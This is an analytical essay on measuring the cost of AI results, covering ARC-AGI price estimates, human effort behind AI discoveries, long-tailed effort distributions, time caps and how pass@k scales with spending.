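The first two prices in the table are the reported costs divided by 57 million tokens. The $3,000 comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, and the $3,400 from Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In March 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. The foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop thought this was closer to the true cost, but warned that it was "still a proxy". In December 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o3-pro.

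The number of tokens was the same in every estimate. Anyone who cited the $30,000 figure as proof that o3 was hopelessly expensive relied on an assumption that the foundation later dropped. Even the lowest estimate was far above the roughly $5 per task that the foundation had paid people to solve the same puzzles.

These are costs per task tried, solved or not, which makes them more complete than the usual figures for mathematical proofs. At $4,560 per task and a score of 87.5%, each solved task cost about $5,200. Customers could not buy this performance at any of these prices because OpenAI released a different version of o3. On the same 100 tasks, ARC Prize measured scores of 41% for the released model at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

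The price of a similar score has since fallen sharply. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that V4 Flash, a Chinese model, reached 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026 at 2 cents per task. o3 had cost $4,560 per task 19 months earlier, about 228,000 times as much. That comparison exaggerates the fall, because drawing 1,024 samples per task was an expensive way for o3 to gain its last 12 points. With 6 samples, o3 cost $26 per task, about 1,300 times as much as V4 Flash, for a lower score.

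The cost difference is similar on ARC-AGI-2, which is newer and harder. The released o3 at medium effort solved 2.9% of its tasks at $2.52 per task, or about $87 per solved task. V4 Flash solved 61.4% at 4 cents per task, or 6.5 cents per solved task, which is about 1,300 times cheaper. Higher scores are cheap too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the computing budget for competition entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents per task, excluding the entrants' own work.

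ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, puts the model in small game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives costs for a whole run of the test, so they aren't directly comparable with the cents per task above. Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the foundation's standard software, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with software that preserves its earlier reasoning between moves.

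Higher effort settings also often cost less. With the standard software, Astra's medium-effort run scored only 38.6% and cost about $48,000, because the model needed more moves per game than at higher effort and every move uses tokens. Someone who saw only that run would have overestimated the cost of the test and underestimated the model's ability.

### The people behind a result

According to *AI's Shift from Gold Medals to Cost-Effective Quantitative Success*, a summary by Data Party THU, Tao also argued in his thread that the total cost should include the time of highly paid experts who monitor a system, even if they never step in. A log of prompts would not show the time they spend monitoring.

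For everyday work, human time can be the largest cost. Suppose a model drafts a contract review for $1, and a lawyer checks it for $50 and redoes it for $300 if it is wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, a finished review costs on average 1 + 50 + 0.3 × 300, or $141, of which $140 pays for the lawyer. That is less than half the $300 the review would cost without the model.

In research, it is harder to say what the people contributed, as two of Anthropic's results show. Digital signatures let a recipient verify who sent a message. HAWK, a scheme for producing them, was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength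 of HAWK's keys. The model took 60 hours to find it, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

One copy of the model writing steadily for 60 hours can't account for the $100,000. At 50 tokens per second, it would produce about 11 million tokens, which would cost about $2,200 even at $200 per million. Most of the money must have paid for something else, such as copies working in parallel or a model rereading its earlier work, which developers also charge for.

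The usage costs don't include the researcher's time. At $200 an hour, 60 hours would add $12,000, a small increase, but three months of preparation would add about $100,000, doubling the total. The researcher's knowledge also matters, because a company without a cryptographer could spend the same $100,000 on usage and fail. That figure covers only one successful attack, and the cost per broken scheme would also include whatever Anthropic spent on schemes it failed to break.

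The other case turned into a dispute over how much people had contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. As of early October nobody knew what the system does. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

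Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The cost of the discovery depends on how much direction biologists gave the agents, though the computing bill is the same either way. If the agents started from a general request to look for something new, then 20,000 agent-hours is a fair measure of the search. If biologists had already told them which families of enzymes to examine, those hours cover only the last stage, and the full cost includes the years of training and research the biologists needed to know where to look. A laboratory that wanted to do the same for another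 question would need to know whether to budget for biologists as well as 950 agents.

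## Why average effort misleads when effort is unevenly spread

OpenAI put the average for its October results at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each. The average would be the same if all 372 results had taken three hours, or if 371 had taken one hour each and one had taken 745. In the second case, the average would be three times too high for 371 of the results and about 250 times too low for the other.

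The mean, usually called the average, is the total effort divided by the number of results. The median is the effort behind the middle result, so half the results took less and half took more. The top share is the fraction of all effort that went into the results that took the most effort, such as the top tenth. In a long-tailed distribution, a few very large values make up much of the total, so the top share is high and the mean is well above the median.

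Some sets of costs have no long tail. Astra's six solutions of Erdős problem 74 cost between $47 and $271, with a mean of $159 and a median of $167, so either figure describes them well. The mean is also useful for budgeting, because multiplying it by the number of results gives the total cost. But when costs have a long tail, the mean is a poor guide to what a typical result took, and a worse one to what the hardest result took.

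### How far apart the mean and the median can be

A common model for long-tailed data is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the effort follows a bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply. For example, a problem that needs twice as many steps as another, with each step taking three times as long, takes six times as long overall.

The width of the bell curve, σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the effort. With σ = 1, about two thirds of results take between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. Two formulas then give the quantities that matter here:

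mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

top tenth's share = Φ(σ − 1.28)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve to the left of a point x standard deviations above its centre. It equals 50% at x = 0, 84% at x = 1 and 16% at x = −1. The formula uses 1.28 because the top tenth of a bell curve starts 1.28 standard deviations above the centre. Weighting each result by its effort moves the centre up by σ standard deviations, so more of the curve lies beyond that point. If all results take equally long, σ is zero and the formula gives Φ(−1.28), or 10%, as it should.

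Here is what a mean of three hours could conceal:

| σ | Median | Results that took under three hours | Where the top tenth begins | Top tenth's share of all effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 hours | 60% | 5.0 hours | 22% |
| 1 | 1.8 hours | 69% | 6.6 hours | 39% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 hour | 77% | 6.7 hours | 59% |
| 2 | 0.4 hours | 84% | 5.3 hours | 76% |

OpenAI's announcement gives only the mean, so any of these rows could describe the October release. If σ = 1.5, half the results would have taken less than an hour, and a mathematician who expected a typical result to take three hours would overestimate the time threefold. The 37 results that took longest would have averaged almost 18 hours each. Someone who concluded from the mean that the model can't make use of a long run would be wrong about these results, which are the best evidence of its limit.

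### When one result sets the average

Suppose 371 results cost $500 each and one costs $3 million. The total is $3,185,500, so the mean is about $8,560, while the median is $500. The expensive result accounts for 94% of the spending. If the developer leaves it out, the mean falls to $500.

Both means are correct, but they cover different sets of results, so a reader needs to know which results each one includes. A mathematician may hear "$8,560 per result" and decide against trying a problem that would have cost $500, or hear "$500 per result" and assume that the best result in the collection also cost about that much.

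This question matters for the October release because OpenAI obtained its most important result outside its standard procedure. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 199-page proof of a weaker version shows that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the strip on each side. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University called this by far the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics yet, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

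OpenAI's announcement doesn't state whether the three-hour average includes this proof. If it does, the proof took at most about 1,116 hours, the total for all 372 results. If it took 500 hours, the other 371 results averaged only about 1.7 hours each. If the average excludes the proof, readers can't use it to estimate or limit the time spent on the result that mathematicians rated highest.

### Measured spreads in agents and reasoning models

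OpenAI has not published the spread of effort for its mathematical results, but researchers have measured it for several other kinds of AI work. One of the larger data sets comes from a 2025 competition on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which AI agents answer questions about industrial equipment such as chillers. All entrants had to use the same language model. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,196 completed runs in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* and found that the 10% that used the most tokens accounted for 42.5% of the total. In the development phase, which supplied most of the runs, the median run used 54,000 tokens and the mean was 110,000.

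The lognormal model fits reasonably well here. A mean about twice the median implies a σ of about 1.2, and the formula then predicts a top-tenth share of 46%.

Most of the tokens went to questions that the agents could almost never answer. Questions about work orders, which require an agent to search and combine maintenance records, made up 27% of the runs but used 59% of the tokens. Runs on the other questions used about 62,000 tokens on average. Agents completed the three work-order tasks in the development phase in fewer than 1% of runs, and never completed those in the final phase. Averaging only over successful runs would have left out more than half of the tokens.

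Long tails can also occur when every attempt succeeds. When Moon ran Claude Fable 5 once on each of the 30 AIME problems, it answered them all correctly. The median call cost 10.5 cents and the mean was 21.6 cents. The most expensive call cost $1.99, or 31% of the total, and without it the mean would have been 15.5 cents. One call can shift the mean this much in a small sample, so Moon's 95% confidence interval for the mean is wide, from 11 to 37 cents.

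The effort spent on programming tasks also has a long tail. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as coding agents four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests. The most expensive problem took about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest. Across a model's four runs on the same problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much.

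The extra tokens often didn't improve the results. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest of the four runs to the next cheapest and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models can't reliably recognize tasks they can't solve.

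It is also hard to predict which problems will use the most tokens. About 7% of the tasks that experts thought would take a programmer less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models' forecasts of their own token use were only weakly to moderately correlated with actual use, and were systematically too low. The wording of a task also affects token use, but less than the choice of problem does. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by about 30%.

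### Why search produces long tails

Computer scientists found the same pattern decades ago in combinatorial search, where a program looks for a combination of choices that satisfies a set of constraints, such as a timetable without clashes. The program makes one choice at a time and backs up when it reaches a dead end. *Solution-Guided Multi-Point Constructive Search for Job Shop Scheduling* (2011) describes an experiment in which Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues solved a single problem many times, changed only the random order in which the program considered its choices, and recorded the effort each time.

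The run times had heavy tails, meaning the share of runs still unfinished fell more slowly than any exponential curve. According to *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019), Gomes and colleagues found that a power law described them very well.

Effort is unevenly spread because some wrong turns take far longer to undo than others. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) explains that a search can enter a branch that takes exponentially longer to explore than the branches before it. If a program makes a mistake with five yes-or-no choices left, it has to rule out at most 32 combinations before it can back up and correct the mistake. With 30 choices left, it may have to rule out more than a billion. Similarly, a model looking for a proof may commit early to an approach that can't work and then spend hours proving lemmas for it.

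The remedy is to give up early and start again with different random choices. Suppose a run is equally likely to solve a problem in one hour or in 100. The average is 50.5 hours. A developer who stops every run after an hour and starts a fresh one will need two runs on average, which take two hours. Montanari and Zecchina, in *Boosting search by rare events*, describe the situation in which this works, where a program hangs on a problem that another random run of the same program solves quickly.

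Restarts are now standard in most of the best SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts help whenever an algorithm's run times are long-tailed. But the gain can be modest. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* found that the best restart time made the ProbSAT solver about 1.4 times as fast on average. Restarts can also hurt. In *Counting-Based Search*, they made every method tested worse on one puzzle, the Market Split Problem.

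AI developers can get a similar benefit by running many copies of a model in parallel and stopping them all as soon as one succeeds. This helps if long run times come from bad luck within a run, but if a problem takes every run 200 hours, restarting after ten will never solve it. Bai and colleagues typically found a twofold difference between runs on the same problem, which suggests that much of the tail in coding comes from the problems themselves. But four runs are too few to rule out rare failures. If one run in 20 goes badly wrong, more than 80% of problems will have no such run in four tries.

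Language models also have a source of long tails unrelated to backing up. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) took 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chats and had a model answer each one 100 times. The longest tenth of the answers to a prompt contained 36% of the text on average, and the 99th-percentile length was about 11 times the median. A model stops writing when it produces a special end marker, and once it has begun certain answers, it is much less likely to produce that marker soon. For example, a model writing a long structured data file is very unlikely to stop before closing the last bracket.

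A mixture of fast and slow cases is enough to produce a heavy tail, even if no single case has one. Take a list of problems, each with its own fixed chance p of falling in any given hour of work, and suppose that these chances are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after n hours is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

Half the problems are solved in the first hour. A tenth remain unsolved after nine hours, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every problem had the same 50% chance of being solved each hour, fewer than 0.1% would remain after 11 hours. The mean time to solve a problem from the mixed list is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. A developer who works through such a list will still report a finite average, but only because the list is finite or the developer gave up on the slowest problems.

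*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* proves a more general version of this for the length of a model's answers. In its tests of fit against measured lengths, a lognormal passed for 60% of the prompts, and a related distribution with a heavier tail passed for more than 90%. If mathematical effort is distributed the same way, the lognormal table above may understate the extremes. Chat answers differ greatly from research proofs, but *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) also found heavy tails in answers to school mathematics and short programming problems, using ten prompts of each type.

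### What a time limit hides

Developers can't let every attempt run until it succeeds, so they either set a limit in advance or stop when they lose patience. When they stop an attempt before it succeeds, they don't learn how long success would have taken. Statisticians call this censoring.

Suppose a developer has ten problems. Its system would need 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 20, 60, 200 and 1,000 hours to solve nine of them, and would never solve the tenth. The developer stops each attempt after ten hours. The system solves the first five problems in a total of 12 hours, an average of 2.4 hours per result. It also spends ten hours on each of the other five, which brings the total to 62 hours, or 12.4 per result.

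With the same system and the same problems, other caps give very different averages:

| Cap | Problems solved | Median of successes | Mean of successes | Total spent | Spent per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 5 | 2 hours | 2.4 hours | 62 hours | 12.4 hours |
| 100 hours | 7 | 3 hours | 13.1 hours | 392 hours | 56 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 9 | 5 hours | 144 hours | 2,292 hours | 255 hours |

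The mean time of successful attempts rises sixtyfold from the first row to the last, though the system is no slower. It has to rise, because each higher cap lets in slower successes. An average over successes therefore mostly reflects how long the developer was willing to wait. Longer runs might solve many more problems or almost none, depending on the system and the problems, and a mean of three hours is compatible with either.

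The median of the successes changes much less, from 2 hours to 5, but it still leaves out the failures. The median over all ten problems is 12.5 hours, halfway between the fifth and sixth times. The developer can work this out with a cap of 100 hours, even though three problems remain unsolved. With a cap of ten hours, the developer can tell only that the sixth problem takes longer than ten. When a system solves fewer than half of the problems it tries, as in October, the median time for the whole list is longer than the cap, if it exists at all.

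Many successes shortly before the cap suggest that more would have followed, but a lack of successes in that period is only weak evidence that the system had run out of problems it could solve. In the example, the system solves nothing between the fifth hour and the tenth, but it would have solved two more problems by the sixtieth.

Developers can also avoid the worst of the distortion by counting an attempt that hits the time cap as taking the full capped time, instead of dropping it. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* treats answers that hit a length limit the same way. In the example, this method gives a mean of 6.2 hours per problem tried. That is still too low, since five of the attempts would have needed longer, but readers at least know the direction of the error.

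### What to report instead

A developer could report the ten-hour example in two sentences. The system solved five of ten problems with a cap of ten hours per problem, and the successes took a median of two hours and a maximum of five. The failures used 50 of the 62 total hours. A reader can then calculate the hours spent per solved problem and see that the cap cut off half the attempts.

Larger collections also need upper percentiles, such as the effort that 90% or 95% of results stayed below. The maximum may be an outlier, and the median doesn't show how much effort the most demanding results took. Moon reports the mean, median, 95th percentile and maximum for each model tested on all 30 problems. For Claude Sonnet 5 at its default settings, the mean was 7.0 cents per call, the median 4.1, the 95th percentile 24.4 and the maximum 53.3.

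Before collecting the data, Moon also set a minimum sample size for reporting each percentile. A 95th percentile required at least 20 different problems and a 99th percentile at least 100, so the study gives no 99th percentile. OpenAI's October release, with 372 results, would meet both minimums. A result obtained by a different procedure, like the one on the zeta function, should be listed separately, with its own computation figure and cap. The simplest solution would be to publish the computation used for each result and each failed attempt, about 4,000 numbers in all, and let readers calculate the statistics themselves.

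## How the number of solved problems grows with spending

A batch of results is close to a system's limit only if further spending would add little to it. The relevant measure is the marginal cost, which is the extra spending divided by the number of extra successes it brings. The average cost per result can't show whether more spending would help, because it covers only the successes the developer already has.

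In the earlier ten-problem example, the system solved five problems with a cap of ten hours, an average of 12.4 hours per solution when failures are included. Raising the cap to 100 hours adds two solutions for 330 more hours, or 165 hours each. Raising it to 1,000 hours adds another two for 1,900 more hours, or 950 each. A developer who used the original average to plan for the first two extra solutions would set aside about 25 hours, less than a tenth of the 330 needed.

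These figures apply only if the developer can resume the attempts it stopped. If it has to start them over, the first two extra solutions take 380 hours, or 190 each.

The more a solution is worth, the higher the marginal cost must be before a system counts as near its limit. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of the October model's computation cost $100 to $1,000, so 165 hours would cost $5,500 to $55,000. That is cheap for a famous conjecture but far too expensive for a homework exercise.

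### Counting success over several attempts

A developer can also spend more by retrying. The usual measure of the benefit is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If n attempts have produced c successes, the standard estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures.

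Suppose a system makes ten attempts at a problem and two succeed. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts, and 56 ways to pick three of the eight failures. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

A more obvious formula is 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which gives 49% here. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to show that this formula is biased. Its result is too low on average because it amounts to putting each attempt back before drawing the next, so it can count the same failure twice.

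The standard estimate of pass@k works only for k up to the number of attempts, so ten attempts aren't enough to estimate pass@100. If all ten fail, the estimate is zero for every k it covers, but the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Finding the correct attempt

pass@k counts a problem as solved if a correct answer is anywhere among the k attempts, even if nobody could tell which one it was. The difference can be enormous. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models that are now long outdated up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions for school students, they raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%.

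The researchers then chose a single answer to each problem without looking at the answer key. They tried taking the most common answer and using a reward model, a second model that scores answers. With a hundred times the computation, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so a user without an answer key would have gained less than one percentage point. Taking the most common answer can't find a correct answer that turns up only once in a thousand attempts.

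Retrying works much better when a program can check each attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with tests for each fix, Brown and colleagues raised the share solved by a DeepSeek model from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Retrying could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

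Checkers make mistakes, though, and these matter more as the number of attempts, k, grows, because the additional problems solved are ones the system rarely solves on a single attempt. Suppose a system finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts and the checker accepts one wrong proof in 1,000. After 10,000 attempts, the checker will have accepted about ten wrong proofs along with the one correct proof. Checking proofs in Lean removes nearly all of this risk, provided that the formal statement matches the problem.

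A faulty checker can also make a model appear to have a limit it doesn't have. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on only one problem. Brown and colleagues found that the answer key for that problem was wrong. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, they ran the tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least one of these solutions failed.

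On MATH, the checker compares only the final answer, which is often a short number that a model could guess. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, and it is unlikely that valid reasoning produced all of these solutions. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a far stronger model and GSM8K problems are easier.

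### Why the solved share often rises smoothly

If a system has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it solves the problem within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For any one problem, this probability rises steeply once k is around 1/p and then levels off. The curve for a set of problems with different values of p is much more gradual, because the steep rises come at different values of k.

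If three problems have chances of 50%, 5% and 0.5% of being solved per attempt, a developer can expect to solve 18.5% of them with one attempt at each. The expected share rises to 48% after ten attempts each, 80% after 100, and 99.8% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 30 percentage points until nearly all the problems are solved.

For a longer list, a convenient way to describe how p varies is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The smaller a is, the more the problems crowd towards p = 0. Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts:

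U(k) = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + k)]

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When k is large, Γ(b + k)/Γ(a + b + k) is close to k^(−a), so the unsolved share roughly follows a power law, falling in proportion to k^(−a). With a = 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the number of unsolved problems to about half, and a hundred times as many cut it to about a quarter. With a = b = 1, every value of p is equally common and the formula gives 1/(k + 1), as it did for the mixture of fast and slow problems in the previous section.

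This is because the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. For a Beta distribution, the share of problems with p that small is proportional to k^(−a), so the unsolved share is too.

Brown and colleagues had found curves of roughly this kind without explaining them. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that these curves were puzzling, because the chance of failing on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. In the data for the Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems, they confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average over problems followed a power law. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the density of p near zero does too. If all problems were equally hard, the average would fall exponentially.

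Their fit for the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, is

−log(share solved) = 4.113 × k^(−0.370)

with the natural logarithm. It shows how quickly the marginal cost can rise even while the curve looks healthy:

| Attempts per problem | Share solved, from the fit | Extra attempts per extra solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | |
| 10 | 17% | 57 |
| 100 | 47% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 3,500 |
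| 10,000 | 87% | 62,000 |

The last column assumes that the developer makes every attempt, even after solving a problem. Stopping at the first success would reduce the 62,000 to about 10,000, still around 200 times the marginal cost at the start. The rise from 73% to 87% is by far the most expensive part, though it looks like steady progress on a chart with a logarithmic scale for attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used their explanation to forecast results. They used a modest number of attempts to estimate how p varies across problems, then calculated what more attempts would achieve. On artificial data, for which they knew the right answer, this method had about a tenth of the error of extending the curve directly.

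Brown and colleagues suspect that power laws are common in published data partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers prefer to write about striking patterns. Nobody chose open conjectures to have a spread of difficulty for AI, so the share that AI solves may grow differently with spending. Even among benchmarks, Brown and colleagues found exceptions, such as a set of competition problems in Lean on which their formula fitted one model's curve poorly.

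### Measurements from 2026

Recent experiments have had mixed results on how much extra spending helps. In the token-budget tests by McFadyen and colleagues, larger budgets turned failure into success on a long simulated cyberattack but barely changed scores on medical questions. Two newer studies tested AI systems on machine learning research, where solutions vary in quality and there is no single point at which a problem is solved.

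*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight research tasks, such as choosing the data for training a small language model. The model designed experiments, and a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Each run had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The paper measured efficiency by comparing the processor time that the model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score. A model that needed half the expert's time had an efficiency of 2.

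Claude Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On the six tasks in this comparison, this made it 1.38 times as efficient as at maximum effort and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

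The quality of the final solutions rose less, from 0.92 at low effort to 1.11 at maximum effort, on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. The margins of error were wide. More thinking seems to have mainly saved experiment time on these tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the benefit of repeating whole runs. They launched up to three runs on a task, kept the one with the best score on a validation set, and reported its efficiency on a separate test set against the cost of all the runs. This is a good design, because it counts the cost of discarded runs and doesn't reward a run for getting lucky on the validation set. But three runs are very few. A run of Opus 5.5, the best model, cost $282 on average, while an expert attempt cost $9,123, enough for 32 runs. Jaffe and Sherburn think that agents could do much better if they spent as much as the experts, but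 their curves stop far short of that budget.

The benefit of a longer run also depended on the model. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, Fable 5.1 improved its solution in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5 might have decided that those hours were mostly a waste.

Short runs were still good for ranking the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the scores using only the first five hours, the models' order had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their order after 40 hours. A buyer who only wants to know which model is better may not need a long test, but a short one won't show how much a model could achieve with more time.

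Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, turned 1,000 published AI papers into tasks in which a system tries to beat the paper's own method, and tested 16 models on ten of the cheaper tasks. Among runs on the same task, the score had almost no relation to the processor hours used or the number of turns the agent took. The rank correlations were at most 0.22 in magnitude, and any trend was slightly negative. The researchers concluded that better methods improve results and that more spending does not.

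The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Every run had the same limits of 30 processor hours and 200 turns, and the agents decided how much to use. Suppose one run finds a good method in two hours and stops. Another is stuck after two hours, continues until hour 20 and ends up with a mediocre method. The extra 18 hours helped the second run, but comparing the two runs shows more effort with a worse result. Bai and colleagues saw something similar in coding, where agents generally used more tokens on the problems they failed.

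To measure the effect of a larger budget, an experimenter has to change only the budget, as Jaffe and Sherburn did with their effort settings. The result from Lu and colleagues supports the narrower conclusion that the top models in their ranking didn't win simply by using more of the allowance.

### Where extrapolation fails

A curve measured at small budgets can be too optimistic or too pessimistic about larger ones. It will be too optimistic if the attempts share a defect. Brown and colleagues used the same prompt for every attempt at a problem and relied on randomness in the model's word choices for variety. If a prompt reused this way misstates a conjecture, every attempt fails. If the chance of such a fatal mistake is 30%, the developer's chance of success can't exceed 70%, however many attempts it makes.

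Problems that the system can't solve at all have a similar effect. The Pythia models that did well on MATH with enough attempts solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Even 10,000 failures don't prove that a problem is impossible for a model, since its chance of success per attempt could still be about 3 in 10,000. But if half the problems are impossible for the model, the solved share will level off at 50%, while a power law fitted to the early data will keep rising towards 100%.

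Extrapolating from repeated attempts will underestimate what more money can achieve if the developer has a better way to spend it. Rybin compared OpenAI's curve for longer reasoning with drawing several answers and keeping the best, and found that success grew faster with longer reasoning. The difference may be larger for research problems, where a proof can take more continuous work than a short attempt allows. Brown and colleagues expected gains from giving the model a checker's feedback or letting it see its earlier attempts, but tried neither. A coordinated run of 10,000 agents that share partial results is also a different method from 10,000 separate attempts, so its curve has to be measured separately.

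### What a tenfold budget would add to a 9% success rate

OpenAI's October model produced results on about 9.3% of roughly 4,000 problems. Suppose that each problem got one attempt, and that OpenAI now pays for up to nine more at each problem that is still unsolved. The number of new results depends on how the 9.3% average arises:

| Chance of success per attempt | Solved after up to ten attempts | Attempts per extra result | Solved problems the model would solve again |
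|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3% on every problem | 62% | 11 | 9% |
| Beta distribution, a = 1 | 51% | 15 | 17% |
| Beta distribution, a = 0.3 | 38% | 24 | 31% |
| Beta distribution, a = 0.1 | 25% | 46 | 53% |
| 100% on some problems, zero on the rest | 9.3% | no extra results | 100% |

In each Beta row, b is set so that the average chance is 9.3%. All five rows fit the same published success rate, but their predictions range from zero to about 2,100 new results, on top of the 372 OpenAI already has.

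The first row shows the largest share of problems that independent repeats of the same attempt could solve. If the average chance of success is fixed, higher chances on some problems mean lower chances on others, and over repeated attempts the losses on the harder problems outweigh the gains on the easier ones. The success rate alone therefore shows only that ten attempts per problem would solve between 9.3% and 62% of the problems. It doesn't show whether the October batch was near the model's limit, because the batch had already reached the limit for attempts of this kind in the last row but was far below it in the first.

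These bounds apply only if the extra money buys more attempts of the same kind. If OpenAI instead spent it on runs ten times as long, the model might solve problems it has no chance of solving in three hours, and the solved share could in principle exceed 62%. The 9.3% rate can't be used to estimate whether longer runs would do this.

A developer could narrow the range by running the model again on the 372 problems it solved, which would take about a tenth of the original number of attempts. The last column of the table shows the results to expect. Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated successes on Erdős problem 74 suggest a row near the bottom of the table, but their mixed results on problem 548 do not, and two problems are far too few to decide.

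Retrying some of the failures would be more direct. One more attempt at each of 200 randomly chosen unsolved problems would produce about 19 successes in the first row, about ten in the row with a = 0.1, and none in the last. Ten-hour attempts at another 200 would help show whether longer runs are a better use of the money.

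## The most expensive efforts, on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on one problem for several days. They solved it, at a cost that OpenAI put in the millions of dollars. In October, OpenAI released a large batch of cheap results, which took an average of three hours each. That batch seems to have come from the same model or a later version, because OpenAI attributed it to an "internal frontier model" and linked those words to its September announcement. So three hours per result was not the most effort the model could put to good use.

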